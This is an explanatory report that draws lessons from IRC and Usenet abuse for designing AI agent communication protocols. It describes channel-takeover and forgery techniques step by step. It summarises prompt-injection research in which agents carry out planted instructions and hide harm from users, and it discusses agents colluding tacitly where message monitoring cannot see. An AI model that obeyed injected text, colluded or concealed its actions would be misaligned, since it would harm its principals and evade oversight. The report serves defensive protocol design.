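# What abuse of IRC, email and peer-to-peer networks teaches about designing communication protocols for AI agents

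## Open networks and the ways they are abused

An open network is one that anyone can join by following its published protocol, without asking permission. Examples include email, Usenet (a worldwide system of discussion groups that started in 1980), Internet Relay Chat (IRC, a text chat system from 1988) and many peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers exchange files or messages directly. Openness helped these networks spread, but it also let people seize chat channels, forge messages, send millions of advertisements and join under thousands of invented names.

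AI agents are starting to communicate over networks of the same kind. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, and it can send messages and use tools. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is accountable for what it does. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller whose agent arranges a trip with the agents of a railway and a hotel. Agents built by different companies need a common protocol for this, and Google published one, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025.

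In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found from talks with industry that firms rarely connect agents to each other on purpose. But agents can also meet with no central authority governing the contact. In the AI Village, a public experiment the study describes, agents set up their own contact page on the code-hosting site GitHub and listed themselves in public directories of agents.

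### What a protocol fixes

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. It defines what counts as a name, what a message looks like, who may send one, and who may issue control messages. Control messages change the shared system itself, for example by ordering it to delete, stop or hand over a resource. Shared rules let programs written by strangers work together. Email's transport protocol, for instance, defines a role for servers that relay mail, and anyone may run one.

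Server operators can also limit who communicates over an open protocol. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, points out that mail servers often identify unwanted mail by their own rules, so a small server has little recourse when a large one rejects its mail. Operators can also refuse to connect to other services. The chat protocol XMPP lets users of different services talk to each other, but many of its largest deployments do not allow it.

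Some functions need a centre whatever the design. The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, depends on a single agreed list at its root, because a name is useless if it means different things to different people. Two strangers who want to communicate usually need a third party to find each other. For agents, that third party will often be a registry, a shared list that maps names to addresses, keys or descriptions of agents. Participants also need a root of trust, which is a key, authority or fact that they accept without further proof and use as the basis for trusting other things. Web browsers, for example, rely on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the keys of websites. Protocol documents do not specify who supervises these centres. As Nottingham notes, separate bodies took on that role, such as ICANN for the DNS.

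### Five kinds of abuse

Impersonation means sending messages that appear to come from someone else. A fraudster's agent might pose as the hotel's booking agent and collect the deposit.

Takeover means gaining control of a shared resource, such as a channel, a name, a registry or a server, against the will of those who ran or relied on it. An agent that steals the password to a tool registry and points every entry at its own server has taken over the registry. Reid and colleagues also describe a slower route, not yet observed at scale, in which a group of agents gains so much influence over a marketplace or a rating system that nobody can correct it.

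Spam is bulk messaging that its recipients did not ask for, such as an agent posting ten thousand plausible product reviews overnight. Bulk email was never random, because senders mailed near-identical copies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts human spam, which it describes as random and tending to cancel out, with the correlated distortions that AI agents produce. The paper is more convincing when it argues that agents' output can pass automated filters, since a filter that looks for repeated text is less effective when a model writes each message afresh.

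Collusion is cooperation among participants to gain something that the rules or their principals do not allow. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) gives an example in which some agents fabricate news or trading data while others like, repost and confirm it. Reid and colleagues distinguish open agreement, covert signalling and tacit collusion. In tacit collusion, agents converge by watching what the others do, so reading their messages would not reveal it.

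In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants to gain influence that depends on their number. The term comes from a 2002 paper by the computer scientist John Douceur. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that registers four identities and has three of them report good dealings with the fourth, so that the fourth looks trustworthy to a stranger who checks its record. From outside, this looks just like collusion among four agents, but it needs a different remedy. Tying each account to its principal reveals that one owner controls all four identities, but it doesn't stop four separate owners from colluding.

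People also confuse Sybil attacks with impersonation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity scheme for agents, lists both as spoofing. An impersonator presents someone else's credentials, so a credential check stops it. The same check lets a Sybil swarm through because every member has valid credentials of its own.

### Hashes and signatures

Most such checks rely on two pieces of cryptography. One is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different hash. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, says the function must make it infeasible to work back from a hash to the text, or to find a second text with the same hash. If the hash is *n* bits long, finding a text that matches a given hash takes on the order of 2ⁿ attempts.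 Finding any two texts that share a hash takes only about 2ⁿᐟ², for the same reason that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday.

A hash therefore works as a fingerprint. A developer who publishes the hash of a program lets anyone check that a downloaded copy is unaltered. Hashes also make good puzzles. A computer has to try about a million candidates to find a text whose hash begins with twenty zero bits, but checking the answer takes a single step.

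A public-key signature uses a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Alice hashes her message and transforms the hash with her private key. She sends the result, the signature, with the message. Bob hashes the message himself and uses Alice's public key to test whether the signature fits that hash. The test fails if someone changed a word on the way or signed with a different key.

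A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed this exact text. Bob still needs a reason to believe that the key is Alice's. He can get one from a certificate, which is a statement linking her name to her key, signed by an authority he already trusts. The signature also doesn't show that the message is new. A copy sent a week later has the same valid signature, but Bob can detect it by checking a date or serial number in the signed text.

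### Who sent this, may they do it, and are they honest?

Authentication means checking that a message comes from the holder of a given name or key, and signatures do this well. Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated party may do. Neither ensures that the party is honest. A hotel's agent can sign its offer with the right key, and have the hotel's permission to sell rooms, but still claim that a room overlooking a building site has a sea view.

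No cryptographic test will catch that, so people fall back on reputation (a score or record of past conduct) or on a principal they can sue. Reputation is less reliable for agents because an owner can replace the model or instructions behind a name overnight, and the new program gets the old one's good record. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), the classic reputation systems for peer-to-peer networks assume fairly stable identities and do not deal with a participant whose code changes.

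Authorisation can also fail when every signature is genuine. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", a privileged agent persuaded to act for another agent that lacks the same permissions. The resulting order comes from an authenticated agent with the right to give it, even though an agent without that right prompted it.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking an agent to a legally responsible person or company, and separately certifying facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An identifier for each running instance would then point to both kinds of information.

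### The four freedoms of an open network

An open network gives people four freedoms: they can join without permission, run their own server, speak without identifying themselves, and keep their name and contacts when they leave. This report measures the downside of a defence against abuse by how much it restricts these freedoms.

Freedom to join lets people try new uses without negotiating with anyone first, and Nottingham suggests it helped the early internet spread. Because people can run their own servers, no single company decides who may speak. Freedom to leave gives providers a reason to treat their users well. That freedom depends on small technical details, such as whether a contact list comes in a format that a competitor can read, or whether the user or the provider owns the name in an address.

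Anonymity is the hardest of the four to defend among agents, because it makes Sybil attacks easy. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that less anonymity can endanger people's safety, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. As a compromise, they suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the principal's identity and reveal it only when there is cause, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This hides the speaker's identity from the public, but the intermediary still knows it, and anyone who breaks into the intermediary's files could learn it.

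A defence against abuse can make a freedom harder to use without removing it. The email protocol still lets anyone run a mail server, but Nottingham observes that the mechanisms for fighting spam have made this so burdensome that many people rely on a large provider instead. Judging a defence only by the text of the protocol would miss this effect.

### How agents differ from human users

The older networks were built for people, and four differences could keep their lessons from applying to agents. How much each difference matters depends on the abuse and the defence, so its effect has to be tested case by case.

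Copying an agent costs almost nothing. "Proof of personhood" uses biometrics or social ties to give each human one account. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a study of agents and blockchains, concludes that this does not carry over to agents, because they have no body to scan and an operator can duplicate them at will. Reid and colleagues apply the idea to the people behind the agents, giving each human principal one root credential and tying every agent to a principal. That would not limit the number of agents, but a rating system could count the ratings from all of one owner's agents as one. Fake accounts also cost little on the older networks, but each one can now hold a conversation and build up a history.

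Many agents also run on the same model and tend to reason alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When pairs were rewarded for giving the same answer without communicating, two copies of one model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two humans. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for humans. The models often wrote down the right strategy, to pick something obscure, but still matched. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly. So agents with separate owners might coordinate without exchanging messages, which a defence that looks for messages would miss.

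Shared reasoning also makes votes and second opinions less useful. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. With an average correlation ρ between answers, *M* answers are worth about *M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1. Errors from different models still correlated at 0.591. Stronger models do not necessarily avoid this problem. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of a model judged their teammates in the cooperative card game Hanabi. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three observers were wrong together 1.66 times as often as expected after allowing for the difficulty of each case, while two smaller models showed no excess.

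Many honest agents with different owners can therefore have the same effect as a Sybil swarm, giving many answers that reflect hardly more than one opinion. Deleting duplicate answers does not solve this, because identical reports may come from independent observations, and reports that look different may all be based on a single observation. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no method that looks only at the reports can always tell whether they are independent.

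Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene, and that procedures for escalating problems at a human pace will become backlogged. The older networks offer some experience of this, since scripts and worms were fast long before there were AI agents. They offer less experience of fast programs that can also change their plans when someone blocks them.

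Agents may treat text they receive as instructions, which seems to be the difference hardest to reconcile with the lessons of older networks. A conventional server recognises a command by its format and handles everything else as content. A language model reads both as one stream of words, so an attacker can plant instructions in an email or a web page. This is called indirect prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation in advance, which real attackers usually cannot, and the models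 date from 2025.

Agents were still compromised in a later benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026). On average, 19.6% of attacked runs ended with a compromised agent according to an AI judge, and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. These figures can't be compared with the competition's because the attacks and tasks differ. GPT-5 often mistook planted instructions for a legitimate part of the job and carried them out. It also completed the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

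Signatures offer limited protection here, because an honest agent can sign and forward a text that contains someone else's orders. Reid and colleagues describe how such orders could spread through a popular online tool. In their scenario, an attacker hides an instruction in the tool's replies. Some agents obey it, others include it in summaries for their partners, and it reaches dozens of organisations that have never dealt with one another. They advise treating whatever a remote tool returns as untrusted, and stripping out or quarantining anything that reads like an instruction. It will be hard to separate such instructions from legitimate requests when agents work by passing requests to each other in ordinary language.

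## IRC: taking over channels, names and a whole network

Jarkko Oikarinen wrote the first IRC server and client at the University of Oulu in Finland in the summer of 1988. For years afterward, strangers could seize a chat room, or disconnect the person who ran it, without breaking any rule of the protocol. Programmers gradually closed these gaps by changing the server software and keeping central records of who owned what. Those records became a weakness in 2021, when a dispute over the ownership of freenode, then the largest IRC network, left some projects without control of their own rooms.

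### A tree of servers

IRC users connect to a server with a client program, and the servers connect to each other. *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993) requires the servers to form a tree, with exactly one path between any two of them. Each server keeps its own record of who is online across the network and who is in each channel (IRC's word for a chat room), and passes changes on to its neighbours.

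A user picks a nickname of up to nine characters that nobody else on the network is using. The nickname isn't tied to an account, so anyone can take it once the user disconnects. Similarly, a channel exists only while someone is in it. The first person to join becomes the channel operator, who can eject and ban people, make the channel invitation-only, and give other members operator status.

IRC servers kept no record of an empty channel, so they gave operator status to the first person to join, even if someone else had run the channel the day before. Regulars often left a bot (an automated client) in their channel to keep control of it.

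The servers do check control messages. When a channel operator ejects somebody, each server that receives the order first confirms that the sender has operator status in that channel. Any agent network with stop orders, such as the HOLD and VETO messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in 2026, needs an equivalent check. IRC is less strict about joining. Only the user's own server checks whether a channel has banned the user or requires an invitation, and the other servers accept the result without checking it themselves. A server that skips the check can therefore put its users into any channel.

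Network operators are a separate group who help run the servers and can disconnect any user (a "kill") or cut the link between two servers.

### Riding the split

A netsplit happens when the link between two servers fails. IRC servers are connected in a tree, so there is no second path and the network splits into two parts. Both parts keep working, but the people in each see everyone in the other quit. When the link returns, the servers exchange their lists of channels and members and merge them. Under the 1993 protocol, anyone who had been a channel operator in either part was an operator after the merge.

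Attackers took over channels this way, and IRC users called it "riding the split". Suppose Alice runs #books, everyone in the channel uses server A, and Mallory uses server B.

1. The link between A and B fails. On A, #books carries on with Alice as its operator. On B, the channel has no members left and ceases to exist.
2. Mallory joins #books on B. The server treats it as a new channel and makes Mallory its operator.
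3. The link returns. A and B merge the two channels, and Alice and Mallory are now both operators.
4. Mallory takes away Alice's operator status, ejects her and bans her from returning.

Alice could do the same to Mallory at step 4, so whoever was faster won, and both attackers and defenders used bots. Instead of waiting for a split, an attacker could cause one by flooding a server with traffic.

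The trick also opened private channels, because the merge overrode a channel's access settings (Kalt, 2000, *Internet Relay Chat*). Mallory could join the new channel on B without an invitation. After the merge, Mallory was in the real channel and could see its members and possibly some of its messages.

Two people could also end up with the same nickname during a split. When the servers reconnected, the 1993 protocol resolved the collision by disconnecting both of them. Mallory could therefore force Alice off the network by taking the name "Alice" on server B and waiting for the link to return, though Mallory would be disconnected too. If Alice was the only operator of #books, the channel would then have none. Once the remaining members left, the next person to join would become its operator.

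Some of the attackers were network staff. In Undernet's *Interview with Carlo Wood* (1997), Wood, a Dutch programmer known as Run, recalled helping to start a channel for gay teenagers on EFnet, the main IRC network. A network operator objected to it, and the attacks that followed included kills. Wood wrote a bot program with four connections inside the channel and five outside. By his account, it kept operator status through 300 consecutive kills while five network operators hunted it, until a bug let them win. He concluded that nobody could defend a channel properly from the outside, because the fault was in how the servers communicated.

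A simple script was enough to do all of this. An agent registry would have the same flaw as IRC if it kept copies on several servers and gave an unused name to whoever claimed it first. The copies will sometimes lose their connection to each other, and an agent can watch for that moment, as IRC bots did.

### The timestamp rule

Wood solved this by recording when each channel began and giving the older one precedence after a split. He proposed the rule in 1993 to Undernet, a small network that had broken away from EFnet a few months earlier. *The History of the Undernet* (Mirashi and Brown, 2020), which Mirashi began in 1993, dates the proposal to 24 May, the first release to 28 June and the upgrade of four servers to 1 July. In November 2000, an Undernet programmer refined the rule by adding the channel's timestamp to the message that reports a user joining, and some accounts date the rule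 itself to that change.

EFnet's maintainers rejected Wood's code, in his view because he was a nobody. Roger Espel Llima later wrote a version for EFnet, and *Protocol changes for +TSora* (1996) sets out its rules in full. Suppose Alice created #books at time 1000, counted in seconds, and Mallory recreated it at time 5000, during a split. When the link returns, each server sends the other its timestamp for #books, the channel's settings and a list of members with the operators marked.

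| | Alice's side | Mallory's side |
|---|---|---|
| Own timestamp | 1000 | 5000 |
| Timestamp received | 5000 | 1000 |
| What the servers do | Admit Mallory as an ordinary member and ignore the operator mark | Remove Mallory's operator status, clear all settings except bans, and accept Alice as operator |
| Timestamp afterwards | 1000 | 1000 |

Mallory stays in the channel but has no power there. Commands from Mallory's side may still be in transit, so the servers on Alice's side flag Mallory and ignore any changes Mallory makes to the channel's settings. They still carry out Mallory's ejections, because Mallory can only have ejected someone who was on the same side of the split. If the two timestamps are equal, both sets of operators keep their status. The servers reach the same final state whatever order the messages arrive in, which matters when several splits end at once.

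The older channel wins only if it still has an operator. If Alice has gone by the time the link returns, Mallory remains operator and the channel's timestamp becomes 5000. An attacker could still take over the channel by disconnecting Alice first, so Espel Llima's version also put timestamps on nicknames. If two different users have the same nickname, the servers disconnect only the one who took it more recently. If both connections come from the same username and machine, the servers disconnect the older one, which is probably a dead connection that its owner has replaced.

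This depends on the servers' clocks. If the clock on Mallory's server runs 4,500 seconds slow, the new channel gets the timestamp 500 instead of 5000, and Alice loses her status. Servers compared clocks when they linked and corrected for the difference, mainly to catch the occasional machine with a badly wrong clock. Undernet did without this and had no trouble.

A dishonest server operator was harder to guard against. Servers accepted channel descriptions only from other servers, so an ordinary user couldn't forge a timestamp, but someone who ran a server could change its software to send any timestamp. An easier method was to have the server grant operator status directly, which reset the channel's timestamp to 0 and switched the protection off. Espel Llima's version needed this exception to work alongside servers that had not yet upgraded. In a companion specification, also titled *Internet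 Relay Chat*, Kalt (2000) admits that servers mostly treated their neighbours' data as correct and identified each other only by an unencrypted password and an address lookup.

Wood said in a 1997 interview that he had made it next to impossible for someone running an Undernet server to take over a channel. Undernet's network operators could still do it through a special service, but the service logged each use and announced it to other operators. Users also had to trust Wood. He admitted in the same interview that he had hidden code in the server software that would cause a slow, hard-to-trace crash, to punish rival networks that copied the software. The crash happened on Undernet itself, and even after he confessed, the other programmers needed three weeks to find the hidden code.

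Agents would need less of this trust if they used signatures. If Alice had signed the record that created #books, Mallory could not have posed as its creator. But a dishonest registry could still sign a rival record with a different key and give it an earlier date. No one could detect the false date unless independent servers had logged each claim as it arrived.

### Nick delay and the split of 1996

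The other solution was to prevent the conflict. Under nick delay, when a user vanishes in a split, the servers left behind block anyone else from taking that nickname, usually for up to 15 minutes. Channel delay works similarly for channels that lost an operator in the split. Mallory's server would block Mallory from joining the empty #books until Alice's side reconnected or the time ran out.

*TS* (1996) compares delay with timestamps. Its writer admits to disliking timestamps but had several people, including Espel Llima, check the text. Delay does not require servers to agree on the time or decide who deserves a name. It affects only a server's own users, whereas a faulty timestamp server can disrupt the whole network. But delay also blocks honest people. If Alice reconnects through server B to get around the split, she can't use her own nickname there until the delay ends.

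The delay also expires, so names become free to take if a split lasts long enough. A server that has just restarted has no record of who was online before, so it can't protect their names. Timestamps work however long the split lasts, but the earlier timestamp doesn't always belong to the person with the better claim. If someone who has used a nickname for years restarts their client during the split, a newcomer who took the name before the restart will have the earlier timestamp.

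Neither method stopped a "lag-killer" bot, which didn't need a split. The bot kept one connection near its target and another on a distant server. When the target changed nickname, the distant connection immediately took the new name too, and the two changes collided midway. Espel Llima estimated that this worked about half the time against timestamps and every time against nick delay. Vesa Ruokonen, another reviewer, replied that nick delay locks the name after the first kill, so the bot can't repeat the attack on it. Fast agents could exploit the same lag wherever two servers can each accept a claim before hearing from the other.

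By 2000 the developers who favoured delay had also changed how channels got their names. Kalt describes "safe channels", in which the user picks part of the name and the server adds five characters derived from the current time. Those characters repeat only after 36⁵ seconds, or about 700 days, so an attacker can't recreate the channel during a split. Joining an empty safe channel also doesn't make a user its operator. Kalt concedes that the names are awkward for people. Agents can handle long identifiers easily, so this would matter less for them, but their principals would still need to know which identifier belongs to the real hotel.

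The argument over timestamps helped to break up EFnet in July 1996. Engen (2000), who took part on the European side, describes the breakup in *The Great Split*. European administrators wanted common rules that limited network operators to dealing with threats to the servers or the network. Some Americans would not give up their right to kill users as they saw fit. One of them ran the largest American hub, a server that connects many others, and several administrators were afraid he would cut their link if they opposed him.

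The Europeans began planning a new network in secret, but someone forwarded their plan to the hub's administrator, and their American supporters withdrew. One night, an American administrator cut the transatlantic link without warning, as he had done before. Four of the planners were online and decided not to reconnect. Fifteen minutes later, they announced by email that the network had split. Most servers in Europe, Australia and Japan joined the new network, IRCnet, which used delay, while most others stayed on EFnet, which used timestamps. Server-to-server protocols now generally rely on timestamps, according to ircdocs.

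### How open server linking ended

Timestamps and delays depend on most servers being honest. In IRC's first two years, almost anyone could run a server. *Early IRC history*, by Ian and Helen, records 12 users on 38 servers in July 1990, and one of the two recalls setting up a few extra servers that spring just to bring the total to 100.

A new server had to connect to an existing one, and eris.berkeley.edu let any server connect without a password. Stenberg's *History of IRC (Internet Relay Chat)* quotes Greg Lindahl, who led the opposition to eris, as saying that people were attaching servers to it and "nick-colliding everyone". Someone with their own server could introduce a user with someone else's nickname without waiting for a split, and the protocol would then disconnect the real holder.

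The administrators of eris refused to close it, so in August 1990 Lindahl and others added a Q-line (Q for quarantine) to their servers' settings. A server with a Q-line against eris drops its link to any neighbour that announces eris to it. Since each server announces all the servers behind it, this shut out eris and every server connected to it, directly or through others, and no server could stay linked to both sides. Lindahl first persuaded the administrators of the hubs, and almost everyone else followed them.

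The result was the Eris Free network, or EFnet. Mirashi and Brown quote documentation from October 1990 that lists about 95 servers on EFnet, with about as many users, and 15 servers on its rival, the Anarchy network. Anarchy later died out.

This also meant that people could no longer freely run their own servers. As EFnet grew, its administrators demanded more and more bandwidth from applicants and, Engen writes, turned most of them away. Laurent Demailly, one of Undernet's founders, said at the network's tenth-birthday event that he had wanted to build a better network, but also that he couldn't get a link to the "real" one (log in Undernet, 2021). Undernet soon became cautious as well. By the end of May 1993 it had a policy on hacked servers and guidelines for new links, and it had briefly quarantined one server on a suspicion.

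A quarantine like this works without a central authority if enough servers refuse to connect to the same neighbour. Agent registries that exchange entries could adopt it unchanged. It would be weaker among agents that contact each other directly, because it would protect only those that chose to apply it. IRC servers were linked in a tree, so a few hubs could apply a quarantine for everyone behind them.

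### Services that remember owners

The loophole that Wood closed with timestamps had let attackers seize channels, but it had also let the rightful owners win them back. Afterwards, he said, channels filled up with people but had no operators, and users had to ask network staff to restore them.

Undernet responded in February 1995 with a channel service named X, and added a second, W, in July. The network ran both programs, and no channel operator could eject them or remove their status. By 1997 they were in about 4,000 channels. DALnet, which had split from Undernet in 1994, let people own nicknames as well.

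Such programs are usually called NickServ and ChanServ. A user registers a nickname with NickServ and sets a password. Anyone who later uses that nickname has to give the password or lose the name. ChanServ records who founded each channel and who may be an operator in it. If Mallory becomes operator of #books during a split, ChanServ can remove that status when the link returns and give it back to Alice. Her claim is stored in a database, so she keeps it even when she leaves the channel or goes offline.

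After registration largely ended takeovers of this kind, attackers flooded people with traffic, tricked them out of their passwords or broke into their computers. Wood joked in 2003 that the floods were his fault, since nobody could attack people through the protocol any more. Many of the floods came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals often commanded over IRC itself.

The services were also an obvious target. By 2000 Undernet's services ran at a single site, so one attack could disable them all. Attacks in January 2001 drove 11 servers off the network. The site that hosted the services withdrew too, and Undernet had only a poor substitute for them until March.

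EFnet and IRCnet refused to let people own channels, and *TS* explains why. A long-standing principle of IRC was that nobody owned a nickname or a channel, and timestamps already undermined it by picking a rightful holder. When the timestamp rule chose the wrong person, the loser would demand a correction, and whoever made it would need a channel service. *Brief History of IRC* also describes opposition to ownership on the original network, even though takeovers were constant there. EFnet later added CHANFIX, a more limited service that restores operators to channels that have lost them.

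Some proposals for recovering a channel needed no central record. Wood suggested in 1997 that operator status should pass to whoever had been in the channel longest. IRCnet's software could make a random member of a "safe" channel its operator after the channel had gone without one for some time. But random choice favours whoever has the most clients in the channel, so an attacker can improve their odds by joining many times under different identities (a Sybil attack). Agents would make this problem worse because they are so easy to copy. They could just as easily stay in a channel for years to gain operator status under Wood's rule.

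Cryptographic keys would not solve this problem. If a channel belongs to whoever holds a certain key, it has no owner once that key is lost. The network can either leave the channel without an owner or let someone assign it a new key, and that person could then give the channel to anyone.

### Freenode, 2021

Freenode opened in 1998 as the Open Projects Network and became the main meeting place for free software projects. According to Stenberg, it peaked in early 2021 at 90,000 users, more than any other IRC network at the time. Volunteers ran the servers and the services, including the database of registered nicknames and channels.

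The volunteers did not own the domain name, freenode.net, which users' programs looked up to find the network. They give their account on the website of Libera Chat, the network they later founded. Freenode had announced in 2017 that it was joining with Private Internet Access, a company that sells private internet connections. The domain and unspecified "assets" went to the company's founder, Andrew Lee, through a holding company. The staff had assurances that the company would not influence how the network ran. MakeUseOf's *freenode developers resign from project following hostile takeover by korean crown prince* reports that the head of staff, Christel Dahlskjaer, had hidden the terms of the sale from them.

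Relations broke down in early 2021, after freenode's website prominently displayed the logo of Shells, another company Lee had co-founded. Dahlskjaer resigned. The staff say she left because she could not or would not explain the advertisement. According to Packet Storm's *Freenode IRC Staff Resign En Masse After Takeover By Koreas Crown Prince*, Lee claims that the staff harassed her until she quit, which they deny. The staff elected Tom Wesley to replace her. Former staff say that Lee then deleted a blog post about the change in leadership, appointed his own person to oversee the infrastructure on 11 May, and put legal pressure on Wesley.

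Lee rejects this version. According to an encyclopedia article titled *Libera Chat*, he says that he had given freenode millions of dollars, that he was entitled to its servers because he owned the company Freenode Limited, and that Wesley had attempted a hostile takeover. Most of the detailed accounts come from the people who resigned. The website It's FOSS complained at the time that everything it had read was a personal attack on Lee. Outsiders can't settle who had the better legal claim without seeing the terms of the sale. The answer made little difference to the network's users, because they had no say in either version.

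Between 20 and 30 staff and developers left in May, and Libera Chat opened on the 19th. That morning, Christian, a departing staff member, explained in a message to the KDE software project, *The status of freenode (the IRC network used by KDE)* (2021), that one of his colleagues had gone public early because he could not accept handing over the users' data. Christian added that none of them could accept it.

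Geerling writes in *Freenode is dead. Long live IRC?* that once projects started to move off Freenode, its new staff, and reportedly Lee himself, began taking over channels for what he calls dubious reasons. They didn't need to exploit a netsplit or a nickname collision, because they controlled ChanServ's central registration records and could reassign any channel they chose. Every server accepted those records as final, which had previously protected channels from takeover by outsiders.

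Lee argued, according to BestHub, that the migration showed IRC working as intended, since the network did not lock anyone in. He had a point, because Libera uses the same protocol, so people could keep their client programs and change one address. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which had been on freenode for more than fifteen years, announced its move on 25 May (FSFE, 2021). BestHub's early figures for Libera are 16,000 users online at once and 19,500 registered accounts.

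But people could not take their names with them. A registered nickname was an entry in freenode's database, so everyone had to register again on Libera. Each project also had to tell its members where it had gone, while freenode still controlled the channel where they would look for the news. According to Wikipedia's *Libera Chat*, Libera averaged about 30,900 users by July 2025, roughly a third of freenode's peak. Some of the difference is due to projects that moved to other chat systems, and IRC had been losing users since about 2005.

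Libera's founders tried to solve the ownership problem through the network's legal structure rather than its software. A Swedish non-profit association runs the network, its staff hold equal stakes, and it has promised never to accept corporate control. The network still has a central database, so users depend on the association's rules and the people who apply them. Libera also restricts anonymity by preventing unregistered users from connecting through a VPN or the anonymity network Tor, and by requiring a verified email address and a real network address to register.

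In the freenode dispute, users read the resignation letters, argued about them and decided for themselves what to do. In a similar dispute, an agent that finds its registry by domain name would keep trusting whoever owns the domain until its principal changed the setting. A principal with thousands of agents could then move them all in minutes. The protocol could make moving easier by tying each agent's name to a key that its principal holds. A new registry could then check the agent's signature without the old registry's help, and the agent could keep its name.

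## Usenet: forged commands to delete messages and create groups

Thousands of sites ran their own Usenet servers and kept their own copies of the messages. No central database recorded who controlled a discussion group, so nobody could have taken over Usenet the way freenode's new staff took over channels. But anyone who could post a message could also send the servers a command, under any name, to delete someone else's message or to create or remove a whole group. In the 1990s, people used forged commands to delete tens of thousands of messages.

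### Commands mixed in with conversation

Usenet users call a message an article and a discussion group a newsgroup. Every article has a unique message ID, a list of the newsgroups it belongs to, and a Path line naming the servers it has passed through. A server stores each new article and passes it to its neighbours, skipping any that the Path line already names. The neighbours do the same until every server that carries the newsgroup has a copy.

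A control message is an article with an extra line that contains a command. *Netnews Architecture and Protocols* (Allbery and Lindsey, 2009) defines the main commands. "Cancel", followed by a message ID, is a request to withdraw that article. "Newgroup" is a request to create a newsgroup, and "rmgroup" is a request to remove one. A cancel may arrive before its target, so the server stores the ID and rejects the article if it arrives later. An article can also carry a "Supersedes" line, which deletes an older article and replaces it with the new one.

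No server has to obey these commands, but many did so automatically based on the sender's name, which anyone could forge. An early rule said that a cancel must show the same sender as the article it deleted, so forgers copied that line. Allbery and Lindsey dropped the rule because it gave no security and only encouraged cancellers to hide their own names. IRC servers could check an order to eject someone because they kept a list of each channel's operators, whereas a Usenet server far from the author had only the text of the article to check.

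Some control messages attacked the servers themselves. CERT/CC (1997), a computer security centre, warned that a malformed control message could run an attacker's commands on a news server, even one behind a firewall. Servers passed these messages on like any others, so the attacks could also reach sites that nobody had targeted, according to AusCERT's *ESB 1997.037* (1997). Prompt injections that agents forward to each other could spread in the same way.

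### Forged groups and forged deletions

Forged commands were normal in the loosely run alt.* hierarchy (a family of newsgroups whose names begin the same way). *Copyright Terrorists*, a chapter of Wendy Grossman's book *net.wars*, recounts how Scott Goehring created alt.religion.scientology in July 1991 with a message sent under a misspelled version of the name of Scientology's leader. In January 1995 a lawyer for the Church of Scientology sent an rmgroup command to delete the group. *The Church of Scientology tries to shut down alt.religion.scientology* (Newman, 1995) reports that the command had little effect because most administrators treated such commands as advice, and several sent newgroup commands to restore the group.

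Most sites obeyed newgroup commands in alt.* automatically but ignored rmgroup commands. An agent registry could easily take the same precaution, since an unwanted entry usually does less harm than a missing one. But this leaves the registry open to clutter, and one Usenet attacker later created thousands of bogus newsgroups on unmonitored servers.

Deletion commands, called cancels, were harder for servers to resist because authors also used them to withdraw their own mistakes. *Cancel Messages*, a guide for Usenet users (Skirvin, 1999), reports that in December 1994 someone calling himself CrackerBuster cancelled every message in two newsgroups, alt.2600 and alt.current-events.net-abuse, and then flooded both with thousands of his own.

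Messages also began to vanish from alt.religion.scientology that month. Its readers responded with a program called Lazarus, which compared the cancels arriving at a server with its log of articles and posted a notice whenever someone had deleted a message from the group. Lazarus did not restore the messages, because some authors had cancelled their own. Volunteers eventually believed they had traced many of the cancels to a Scientologist's account, but no one admitted sending them.

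The largest attack came in September 1996. It deleted more than 30,000 messages from newsgroups used by Jews, Muslims, gay people, feminists and others, according to a San Francisco Examiner report that Smith (1996) forwarded to a mailing list in *Cancelbots in the news*. An internet provider in Oklahoma cut off one customer. The cancels stopped after a few days, and Chris Lewis, a Canadian volunteer, reposted nearly all the missing messages.

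Lewis also ran a program called Dave the Resurrector, which automatically reposted articles cancelled in the newsgroups about network abuse. The program couldn't distinguish forged cancels from real ones, so it often restored articles that their authors wanted to delete. An anonymous programmer known as HipCrime then published NewsAgent, a cancelling program that anyone could use to attack. Later versions used Supersedes lines to replace people's articles with random text.

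### The volunteers who cancelled spam

Lewis sent forged cancels himself, and many administrators were grateful. Goldman's *War of the Cancelbots* recounts that in 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their immigration services in 5,000 to 6,000 of the roughly 9,000 newsgroups. Someone using the name CancelMoose began deleting spam that year. Lewis joined in after cleaning up CrackerBuster's mess, which left him with a working cancelbot, a program that finds articles matching a pattern and cancels them.

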